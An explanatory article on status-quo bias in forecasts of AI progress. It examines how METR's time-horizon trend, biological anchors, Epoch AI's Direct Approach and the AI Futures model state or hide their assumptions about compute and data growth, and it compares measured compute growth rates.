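# Status-quo bias in forecasts of AI progress: how to test their assumptions about hardware and data

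## What status-quo bias means in forecasts of AI progress

Status-quo bias is the tendency to favour the present state of affairs more than its merits warrant. Economists first described it in people's choices, but something like it also affects their predictions. In forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI), it matters most for the computing power that developers use to build AI systems and the data they use to train them. Some forecasters assume that both will keep growing as they have in recent years. Others assume, often without saying so, that the AI of the next decade will resemble today's. Both groups project some feature of the present into the future, but they err in opposite directions.

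### From choices to predictions

In the classic experiments, reported in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), the economists Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave 486 students a questionnaire of decision problems, such as how to invest an inheritance. Some students read a neutral version in which every option was new. Others read a version in which one option was already in place; for example, the inheritance was already invested in a particular company's shares. Most options were chosen more often when they were the status quo. From the pooled answers, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that two options with equal support in the neutral version would split 59 to 41 in favor of whichever one became the status quo. Real decisions showed the same pattern. Only about 3% of Harvard employees switched health plans in a given year, and in every age group, long-enrolled employees held the old dominant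 plan at least twice as often as new employees did.

One of the experiments comes close to forecasting. Students played a water commissioner who had to divide scarce water between a town and its farmers. They read that the previous commissioner had given the town 100,000, 200,000 or 300,000 acre-feet in an earlier drought, depending on the version. Their average allocations to the town were 153,000, 183,000 and 200,000 acre-feet, respectively. Although the students had figures on what each side needed, raising the old allocation by 200,000 acre-feet raised their average by 47,000, a little under a quarter as much.

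The 1988 experiments studied choices, so applying their findings to forecasts of AI is an analogy they did not test. The analogy is imperfect, because an employee who keeps an old health plan saves some trouble, whereas a forecaster who keeps an old number gains no accuracy. In forecasting, status-quo bias means giving the present more weight than the evidence about causes supports. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that forecasters of AI habitually do this by picturing future systems as cheaper, better versions of today's. As an example, Erdil cites a 2016 magazine table of what AI could do, which had no entry for programming, mathematics or answering questions.

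### Two assumptions about the present

A forecaster can assume that a quantity will stay near its present level (the no-change assumption) or that it will keep growing at its recent rate (the constant-growth assumption). Both are bets on the status quo, but this is less obvious with constant growth, because the quantity changes and only its growth rate stays fixed.

If a quantity stands at 1 today and has been growing fourfold a year, the no-change assumption puts it at 1 in five years, and the constant-growth assumption puts it at 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024. If growth slows to a doubling each year, the true figure is 32, so the first forecast is too low by a factor of 32 and the second is too high by the same factor. Small errors in the rate matter too, since threefold growth gives 243, less than a quarter of the fourfold figure. One person can also hold both assumptions at once, for example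 by assuming constant growth for computing power and no change for the methods that use it.

One well-known forecast assumes that the length of the software tasks AI can complete will keep growing at a constant rate. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, estimates how long skilled people take to do various software tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time, called the system's 50% time horizon. In March 2025 METR reported that the horizons of leading systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the longest measured horizon in January 2026 at about five hours. A working month is roughly 167 hours, or 33 times as long, so reaching it would take about five more doublings, or just under three years. If the trend continues, AI will complete month-long software tasks half the time by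 2029.

### When extending a trend is sound

Extending a trend becomes a bias only when the forecaster has not asked what causes the trend and whether that cause can last as long as the forecast runs. The Astral Codex Ten essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of the airspeed record, which climbed through several generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h. An engineer who knew the limits of the last engine type and an economist who knew that no country had reason to pay for the next one could together have predicted the halt, but not from the chart alone. The same test applies to a forecaster who expects a trend to stop. The essay also describes official projections of solar power that predicted, year after year, that growth would level off, while it continued.

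Erdil thinks extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI already does at some minimal level, but a poor one for tasks that AI cannot do at all. For those, Erdil would reason from the resources the human brain needs. That method also relies on an assumption about growth. Erdil's estimate of at least a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030 assumes that the total computing power ever used to develop AI will rise about a thousandfold by the end of the decade.

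Month-long software tasks don't fit neatly into either of Erdil's two kinds, because AI systems already do software work, but a month of it may differ from an hour in more than length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they point out that a time horizon is a statistical estimate tied to a particular set of tasks, unlike the number of transistors on a chip, which can be counted. A time horizon can double steadily even if the process behind it is not steady.

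When a forecaster does not know the cause, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recommends Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb whose median guess is that a process will last about as long again as it already has. If the current growth in AI began seven years ago, the chance that it survives two more years is 7/(7 + 2), or 78%, which leaves a 22% chance of a break before then. This fallback is fragile because it depends on an arbitrary starting date and treats today as a random moment in the life of the trend. Forecasters of AI know a good deal more than how long the trend has lasted, at least about what data centres cost and how long they take to build.

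### Why a good fit cannot show when growth will end

An exponential curve describes a quantity that grows by the same factor in every period. An S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, starts out in nearly the same way, passes a turning point and flattens toward a ceiling. The most common version, the logistic curve, follows the equation

y′ = k · (1 − y/L) · y

where y is the quantity, y′ the speed at which it grows, k its initial growth rate and L the ceiling. While y is far below L, the bracket is almost exactly 1 and the equation shrinks to y′ = k · y, which is the equation of an exponential. At 1% of the ceiling the growth rate is still 99% of k. It falls to half of k only at half the ceiling, which is the turning point.

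Suppose the ceiling on some measure of AI progress is either 100 or 1,000 times today's value. Today's growth rate would be 99% of k in the first case and 99.9% in the second, and nobody measures AI progress precisely enough to tell these apart. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) show in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that the problem can be worse. If growth starts to slow only when the quantity reaches half its ceiling, the curve up to that point is a perfect exponential, and even unlimited, error-free data from before that point would not reveal the ceiling.

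People who fit S-curves to a trend that is still rising tend to predict that it will level off too soon. In a simulated epidemic, Sandberg and colleagues found that the estimated turning point stayed close to the date of the forecast until the real turning point arrived. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) likewise reports that a fitted S-curve flattens "as early and as low" as the fitting procedure permits. Predictions of an imminent peak in world oil production have failed in this way for decades. Fitting an S-curve to a rising trend can therefore amount to a no-change assumption, because the forecaster predicts that things will soon stop changing much.

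METR's data have led to this dispute. Its exponential curve accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of 15 leading models' time horizons (R² = 0.98). Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the same data and got a turning point of 6 June 2025, which has already passed. The S-curve's average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's curve, but this doesn't settle the dispute. METR chose its curve to minimise errors in the logarithm, so comparing raw errors, in which the few longest horizons count most, favours the S-curve. The S-curve also has an extra parameter. Ge and colleagues concede that such comparisons are unfair and that nobody can rule out either shape from the data alone.

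Their better argument is causal. They treat an AI system's ability as the product of two technologies, the basic language model and the later training that teaches it to reason step by step, each with its own S-curve. The product can look exponential as long as each new technology takes off before the last one levels out. On this account, growth continues only if there are further breakthroughs, a claim that can be investigated. Their simple S-curve fared badly. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* shows that the next model released landed above it. This rules out the ceiling that curve predicted, but there may still be a higher one.

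The statistical reanalysis *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* shows how much the choice of shape matters for month-long tasks. It fits four shapes to METR's results, with models up to GPT-5.2, and finds that all four match the past about equally well.

| Assumed path of AI ability | Average date for month-long tasks at 50% success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential growth of the time horizon) | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 |
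| Power law (here, faster than exponential) | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 |
| Quadratic (accelerating) | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 |
| S-curve | almost never | none |

The author considers even these intervals too narrow, because the calculation treats the human completion times as exact. Newer measurements are also uncertain. METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra attributes the wide interval to a shortage of very long tasks and to the best systems having nearly exhausted the test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, November 2026) described capabilities as getting harder to measure. To judge whether the trend can continue to 2029, a forecaster has to look at what drives it.

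### Compute, tokens and scaling laws

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test or run AI systems. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. According to Erdil, frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time, passed 10²⁴ FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros) around early 2023.

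A language model reads text in tokens, units that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. In pretraining, the first training stage, the model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data, token by token. After each batch of predictions a procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output. A rule of thumb connects the quantities:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

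The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP needed per parameter for each training token. Processing a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much, or 4 FLOP. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 2 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If a model activates only some of its parameters on each token, only those count. The rule leaves out some of the compute needed to handle very long texts, and it does not cover later training stages in which the model practises on tasks by generating its own attempts.

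A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's prediction error falls as compute, model size and data grow. A common form is

error = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens, and E the error that would remain however large both became. Researchers estimate E, A, B and the exponents a and b from training runs of different sizes. With an exponent of 0.3, a typical value, ten times as many tokens cut the data term in half. Returns of this kind diminish steeply, which is why steady progress has called for inputs that multiply every year. The formula contains no dates, and it gives prediction error, not the length of software task that a model can finish. Turning it into a forecast takes a separate assumption about how fast the inputs will grow.

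The scaling law also links the hardware assumption to the data assumption. If developers enlarge only the model, the part of the loss due to limited data doesn't shrink, so it is more efficient to increase parameters and training tokens roughly in proportion. Four times the compute then allows twice the parameters and twice the tokens. If compute grows fourfold every year for five years, it increases 1,024 times, and developers must find or generate 32 times as many tokens for the training run.

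Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same result with less compute. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. If compute grows fourfold in a year and methods become twice as efficient, effective compute grows eightfold. The time-horizon trend reflects both compute growth and algorithmic progress, so anyone who extends it to 2029 assumes that their combined effect will keep growing at its past pace, even if the forecast mentions neither.

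## Finding the hardware and data assumptions in a forecast

Any forecast that gives a date for an AI milestone implies some path for compute and data, whether or not its author wrote one down. A reader can recover that path in four steps:

1. Name the predicted outcome exactly, including any success rate or threshold.
2. List the inputs the outcome needs. For a frontier model these are usually spending, price-performance (the computing power that one dollar buys), the length of training runs, algorithmic progress, researchers and training data.
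3. For each input, write down the assumed growth rate and how long it is supposed to last.
4. Mark each entry as stated or hidden. A stated assumption is a number in the calculation that anyone can change. A hidden one leaves no trace there, so the reader has to infer it.

An assumption that appears only as a caveat in the accompanying text does not count as stated in this sense, because the caveat does not change the predicted date. These steps give very different results for four well-known forecasts.

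### Two forecasts that start from a compute requirement

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" predicted when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. As Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains, Cotra first estimated how many FLOP the training would take, using several comparisons with biology. The smallest estimates started from the computing done by a human brain, and the largest counted all the computing done by animal brains over evolutionary history. Cotra weighted and combined these estimates, then projected spending on training, the price of compute and algorithmic progress to find the effective compute available in each year. Transformative AI becomes affordable when the available compute passes the required amount, and the median date for this was around 2050.

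Astral Codex Ten puts the assumed growth of effective compute at 3.6-fold a year, with algorithmic progress contributing about 30% a year. Dividing 3.6 by 1.3 leaves roughly 2.8-fold annual growth in compute itself. The 30% was largely a judgement call. In Cotra's main source, the compute needed for a fixed image-recognition task halved every 16 months, equivalent to progress of 68% a year. Cotra chose a slower rate, partly because researchers cannot directly optimise for a task that no AI can yet do, and wrote that this component had received the least thought.

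These rates have to last a long time, because the estimates span about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take more than two decades to cross even at 3.6-fold a year. The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the whole forecast therefore amounted to little more than the assumption that Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, would continue. Astral Codex Ten replies that every forecast has background assumptions and that the calculation is still useful once this one is granted. Both can be right. The list of projected inputs omits the length of training runs and the supply of data.

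Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated the compute requirement from a scaling law instead. Its Direct Approach (2023) imagines a judge who reads a text and tries to tell whether a model or a human expert wrote it. As the model's prediction error falls toward the minimum in the scaling law, the judge needs more text to decide. Epoch AI asked how much compute a model would need to pass for an expert over roughly the length of a scientific paper, with a default range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. It treated the answer as a soft upper bound, since developers may find a method that needs less compute than imitating human text.

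The Direct Approach then multiplies projected spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic gains, each of which has a ceiling or a capped component. For example, the cost of one training run is capped at a share of world output that ranges from 0.0137% to 1.46%, or roughly $16 billion to $1.7 trillion at the model's starting level of output. These limits make the assumption about how long growth lasts explicit. With the default settings, the median date for transformative AI is 2029.

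Epoch AI's main text says spending on training will rise by 146% to 246% a year, but the appendix that specifies the simulation gives an average of 63%, which matches a range that Epoch AI says it replaced in October 2023. Before any ceiling applies, growth of 63% a year multiplies spending by 11 in five years, while growth at the middle of the newer range multiplies it by about 227. Anyone auditing this forecast should check which growth rate produced the date.

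Data enter the Direct Approach through the scaling law. If parameters and tokens grow in proportion, a million times more compute raises the number of tokens needed from 2 trillion to 2,000 trillion, and the calculation puts no limit on that number.

### What METR's time horizon measures

METR's forecast starts from measured performance instead of a compute requirement. To construct the measure, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled people attempted most of them, and the average time of the successful attempts (a geometric mean) became the length of the task. AI systems then tried each task about eight times. For each system, Kwa and colleagues fitted the curve

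probability of success = σ(β · (log h − log t))

where t is the length of the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is exactly 50%, so h is the system's 50% time horizon.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI can work by itself. AI systems usually finish the tasks much faster than people do. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an AI has an even chance on every two-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times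 shorter than those at 50%.

The human times are for competent people who are new to the project. Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix issues in METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A "month-long task" is therefore a month's work for a newcomer, and perhaps only days for someone who knows the code. The tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, which much real work lacks.

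### What the 2029 date takes for granted

Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon, with release date as the only explanatory variable. On this line, the time horizon doubles every seven months and reaches one working month in mid-2029. The calculation does not include hardware, data or any other input, so its assumption of constant growth covers all of them together.

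Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that slower growth in compute could slow the trend. They attribute most of their uncertainty to future changes in the trend and to doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work, but their 80% interval, about two years wide, accounts for neither. By the test above, the compute assumption is still hidden.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to make the hardware assumption explicit. They estimated how much compute OpenAI had used for research and training since 2018 and found that it had grown exponentially, at nearly the same rate as its models' time horizons. Because the two rose together, a chart of time horizons by date cannot show whether time or compute is responsible for the growth. In their model, growth in the horizon is proportional to growth in compute, and using OpenAI's own spending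 projections delays the date when AI can complete month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033. This result depends on the contestable premise that algorithmic progress is limited by compute for experiments, not by the supply of human or AI researchers.

Some of the past growth in compute came from sources that will run out. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of the growth in frontier training compute since 2020 to longer training runs, and considers runs much longer than a year unlikely. Another source is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model for solving tasks whose answers a computer can check. Developers have scaled up this kind of training quickly from a low base, and *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's 2026 figures, predicts that progress will slow once it takes up a sizable part of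 compute spending.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196.5 days for the whole period and 130.8 days since 2023. Starting from the five-hour horizon of January 2026, the faster rate predicts month-long tasks about 11 months earlier than the slower one. A forecaster who prefers the faster rate because it is more recent is also assuming, perhaps unknowingly, that the scale-up of reinforcement learning will continue.

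Extending the trend also means assuming that developers will keep finding enough training data, including practice tasks that teach models to do longer work. The forecast gives no figure for this, and readers can't infer one from the trend line.

Finally, the forecast relies on a measurement that does not exist yet. METR warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable, and its longest tasks take people about 30 hours, less than a fifth of a 167-hour working month. Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason to expect the roughly straight-line relationship between the logarithm of human time and difficulty for AI to hold for longer tasks. Even if every input keeps growing, progress from 30-hour to 167-hour tasks could be unusually easy or hard.

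### A forecast with its compute path written out

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid AI progress, tried to fix several of these omissions in its December 2025 model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the model, whose predictions include the arrival date of an "Automated Coder", an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project.

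The model extends METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, then simulates how that effective compute accumulates. Researchers, AI coders and compute for experiments produce better software, which multiplies the training compute and so raises effective compute. More effective compute makes the AI coders more capable, which speeds up the next round of research. The model's later stages cover AI systems that also choose research directions better than people do, up to superintelligence.

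The model has an explicit compute path in which growth slows, because the group expects limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which replaces the model's 33 parameters with 8, approximates this path. In the simpler model, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then by a factor that declines from 2 in 2030 to 1.25 in 2058. Compute rises about 28-fold over the five years from 2030, compared with 119-fold if growth had stayed at 2.6-fold a year.

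Compared with the group's earlier model, slower growth in compute and in the research workforce together delayed full coding automation by only about a year. In most simulations, software accounts for most of the progress. The date depends far more on the shape of the horizon trend. METR's note points out that one parameter, which sets whether successive doublings of the horizon get easier, can move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

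The model has no separate entry for data and implicitly treats progress in data as proportional to algorithmic progress. This assumption is easy to overlook because the usual definition of algorithmic progress includes some work on data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, for instance, counts better filtering of training data as a software innovation. A data shortage could appear in such a model only as slower algorithmic progress, and only if someone thought to enter it.

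In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group later added two other ways to estimate the requirement, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue, but it kept the compute path from December 2025.

### The four forecasts side by side

| Forecast | Outcome and central date | Compute path | How long growth lasts | Data |
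|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (2020) | Transformative AI becomes affordable, about 2050 | Stated: about 2.8-fold a year, plus 30% a year from algorithms | Decades | Hidden: no projection of supply |
| Direct Approach (2023) | Enough effective compute for transformative AI, 2029 | Stated: spending, price and algorithms follow past trends | Until the ceilings take effect | Half hidden: the scaling law sets the need, but nothing limits supply |
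| METR's trend (2025) | Month-long software tasks at 50% success, mid-2029 | Hidden: whatever growth produced the past trend | At least until 2029 | Hidden: supply keeps pace |
| AI Futures model (December 2025) | AI can replace a project's coding staff, around 2030 | Stated: about 2.6-fold a year, slower after 2029 | Slows gradually until the 2050s | Hidden in the calculation: proportional to algorithmic progress |

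Of the four forecasts, METR's trend is the most exposed to a hardware slowdown. Biological anchors also depends heavily on hardware, which supplies about four-fifths of its growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale, but it lets a reader enter a slower path and get a new date, which METR's trend does not. The AI Futures model is the least exposed because it already includes a slowdown and gets most of its progress from software. It would be more exposed if software progress depended on compute more than the group thinks.

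The Direct Approach is the most vulnerable to a data shortage. Its compute requirement comes from a scaling law in which more compute brings its full benefit only with more data, and the data must also be of a suitable kind. Epoch AI notes that the scaling law was derived from models trained on internet text, whereas the target is scientific writing.

### Mistakes to avoid

One common mistake is to count the same trend twice. A forecaster might start from the 2029 date and then move it earlier because compute is growing fast, even though that growth helped produce the seven-month doubling. Forecasters can make the same mistake with effective compute. Astral Codex Ten cites Epoch AI's estimates that compute for the largest training runs grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold, for a combined 10.7-fold. Anyone who mistakes the combined figure for compute alone and multiplies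 by 3 again each year will overestimate effective compute 27-fold after three years. Similarly, agreement between METR's trend and the December 2025 AI Futures model is not independent evidence for either, since one was built on the other.

Overlap between inputs also matters in a slowdown. At the rates in biological anchors, a millionfold rise in effective compute takes about 11 years. If compute growth drops from 2.8-fold to 1.7-fold a year, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale, and algorithmic progress continues at the same rate, it takes 18 years. If algorithms also improve half as fast because researchers have less compute for experiments, it takes 22 years.

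Another mistake is to treat a model's default output as its author's belief. Epoch AI warns against reading the Direct Approach this way. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, a co-author of the AI Futures model, got a median of late 2030 from it but personally expected mid-2032. Kokotajlo also added a year to the model's date. He found that replacing the default accelerating horizon trend with a plain exponential would delay the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. An audit should record the model's output and settings separately from the author's own forecast.

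A forecast that doesn't mention data doesn't show that data are plentiful. The author may have checked the supply, forgotten about it, or folded it into another term. Lifland chose a later date partly to correct for data bottlenecks that the model leaves out. For month-long software tasks, an accurate entry would record the assumption that data keep pace until 2029, at an unknown rate.

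## Measuring how fast compute is growing, and what drives the growth

Published growth rates for AI compute range from about 2.5-fold to about 5-fold a year. Over three years, the low rate gives about 16 times as much compute and the high rate about 125 times. The choice of rate therefore matters to a forecaster quantifying the hidden compute assumption behind METR's 2029 date. The rates differ mainly because they measure different things, and partly because some rest on older data.

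### Which series to use

For most forecasts, the natural measure is the compute used in the largest training runs. In 2024 Epoch AI found that training compute grew 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024 among models that ranked in the top ten by compute when they were released. Growth slowed around 2018 to about 4.2-fold a year (90% interval 3.6 to 4.9). For the largest language models, the rate since mid-2020 was 5-fold a year, with a wider interval of 3.1 to 7.3.

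Epoch AI summarised these results as growth of 4 to 5 times a year and checked the figure against known models. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020. At fourfold annual growth, the largest training run would have reached 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. The estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* still gave the growth trend as 4- to 5-fold, but noted that data on closed models are scarce after early 2025. Anyone who quotes that figure as today's rate is assuming that the rate has held steady for well over a year.

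Chip sales are easier to follow because chip makers publish their revenue. Analysts convert different chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing capacity. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew roughly sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI reports that the signs of a slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

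The computing capacity of the largest data centre has grown faster than chip sales. Epoch AI lists a Google site with 80,000 H100-equivalents as the largest in August 2024 and a Meta site with 760,000 as the largest in May 2026, and its fitted trend doubles every seven months. The sites planned for the next two years imply somewhat slower growth. If construction keeps to schedule, the biggest of them, Meta's Hyperion, should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028, a doubling about every eight months from the May 2026 record.

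A fourth option is the total compute available to one developer. Epoch AI used the electrical capacity that OpenAI disclosed to estimate that the company had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 400,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, which is roughly fourfold growth a year. This series suits the forecast of month-long tasks best because it is closest to the measure of compute that Whitfill and colleagues compared with METR's time horizons.

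A yearly growth factor of g corresponds to a doubling time of 12 × ln 2 / ln g months, which lets us compare rates quoted in different forms.

| Series | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs (little data after early 2025) | 4- to 5-fold | 5 to 6 months |
| All compute used by OpenAI, 2023 to 2025 | about 4-fold | 6 months |
| Largest single data centre, since August 2024 | about 3.3-fold | 7 months |
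| World stock of AI chips, 2025 | about 3-fold | 7 to 8 months |
| AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | about 2.5-fold | 9 months |

All of these count arithmetic operations, which is the wrong unit for some questions. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li (2026) estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A forecast based only on chip sales would therefore greatly underestimate how many agents companies can run.

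### Flows, stocks and the choice of starting date

The installed stock of chips can grow at a different rate from chip sales for years. Suppose chip makers sell 1 unit of capacity in the first year, then 6, 15 and 37.5, so that sales grow sixfold once and 2.5-fold a year after that. The stock grows from 1 to 7, 22 and 59.5. In the last two years it grows 3.1-fold and 2.7-fold, still faster than sales, because the sixfold jump made each later year's sales large relative to all earlier sales combined. Similarly, Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the world's stock tripled while new installations grew 2.7-fold.

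The stock of chips also keeps growing after sales level off. If sales in the example stayed at 37.5 units a year, the stock would still grow by 63% in the next year and 39% in the year after. If chip sales stop rising, forecasters should therefore expect compute to keep growing, but more slowly.

An earlier Epoch AI estimate put growth at 3.3-fold a year, or a doubling every seven months. Epoch AI described this as growth in total available capacity, although it fitted the trend to quarterly sales, as it did for the later estimate. The estimates differ mainly because the earlier trend line starts in 2022 and the later one in 2024. Only the earlier line therefore includes the surge in sales from about 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 to 534,000 in the last quarter of 2023, according to totals calculated from Epoch AI's table.

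Gaps in the data probably inflated the earlier figure too. Sales figures for Amazon, AMD and Huawei start only in 2024. Epoch AI considers the effect minimal because these companies made less than 10% of production at the start of that year, but in the table they account for about 25% of the total for the first quarter of 2024. Some of the measured growth between 2023 and 2024 may therefore come from adding companies to the dataset.

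The seven-month figure is a fair description of 2022 to 2025 as a whole. For projecting forward, nine months is the better starting point.

### How a laboratory divides its compute

An AI developer uses compute for three main purposes: the final training runs that produce released models, the experiments and other research that precede them, and serving users. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which 9.6% went to final runs. The rest paid for smaller-scale experiments, synthetic data (training data produced by AI models instead of people), basic research and models that OpenAI never released. At two much smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. Final runs probably account for a somewhat higher share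 of FLOP than of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

The size of a training run is then the product of several terms:

training FLOP = world stock × developer's share × run's share × duration × utilisation

Here the stock is measured in FLOP per second, the run's share is the fraction of the developer's chips assigned to it, and utilisation is the fraction of the chips' top speed that the run achieves. Training compute can grow faster than the world's stock as long as any of the other terms keeps rising, but this faster growth has to end because none of the shares can go above 100%.

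Leading developers' share of the world's AI compute has been rising. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the AI compute operating at the end of that year. If their combined share started at 20% and grew by a third each year, as OpenAI's did in 2025, it would reach about 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. After that, their compute could grow no faster than the chip supply. More recent figures show no sign yet of their growth slowing to that rate. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

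Leading developers' rising shares of the world's compute, together with longer training runs, are more than enough to explain why the largest runs have grown faster than the world's stock. If each year the stock triples, a leading developer's share of it grows by a third, and runs become 1.4 times as long, the largest runs should grow 3 × 1.33 × 1.4 = 5.6-fold a year. The measured rate is 4- to 5-fold, which suggests that the share of each developer's chips used for final runs has fallen slightly over time. This is only a rough check, since the inputs cover different years.

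Training and serving customers compete for the same chips. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to serve it. A developer short of chips may use them to serve paying customers rather than for a larger training run, so growth in training compute could slow even if the company's total compute keeps growing at the same rate.

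### Splitting the growth into causes

Training compute has grown because developers have spent more money, bought better chips, trained for longer and used less precise arithmetic.

Higher spending has contributed most to the growth in compute. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled data on 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. Performance doubled every nine months, or grew 2.5-fold a year, while the cost of the hardware doubled every year. Performance per dollar therefore improved about 1.26-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, three-quarters of the growth in performance came from larger budgets. Budgets can keep contributing this much only as long as somebody is willing and able to keep multiplying them.

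Other estimates of price-performance growth are higher. Epoch AI uses 1.35-fold a year, with an interval of 1.25 to 1.47. By a newer Epoch AI estimate, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation. The newer figure is based on what buyers purchased, so it rises when chips improve and also when buyers move to the latest generation sooner. Buyers can't keep moving sooner forever, which is a reason to use a rate nearer 1.35 or 1.4 for long projections. Improvement in price-performance is the only cause on the list that has recurred with generation after generation of chips.

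Training runs have also become longer, by about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 in the 38 large language models that Epoch AI examined. It expects this to stop at around nine months, because a developer who starts a run early commits it to older technology. Suppose the run must finish on a fixed date. Starting L years before that date gives L years of computing, but with hardware and methods that are L years out of date by the end. If hardware and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, the effective compute of the run is proportional to

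L · e^(−gL)

which is greatest when L = 1/g. With price-performance improving 1.35-fold a year and algorithms 3-fold, g = ln 1.35 + ln 3 ≈ 1.40. The best length is then 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months.

The best length for a training run depends heavily on algorithmic progress. It is a full year if algorithms improve only 2-fold a year, but under six months if they improve 6-fold. Epoch AI's interval for the limit is therefore wide, from 6 to 14 months, and its central estimate for when runs will reach it is May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. The limit is economic rather than physical, so developers can exceed it if they accept some waste, and adding new chips partway through a run would relax it.

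Once training runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute falls from 4.5-fold a year to 4.5 / 1.4 = 3.2-fold, unless developers use more chips to make up the difference. After two years of this slower growth, from mid-2027 to mid-2029, the largest training runs would use about half the compute that the old trend predicts.

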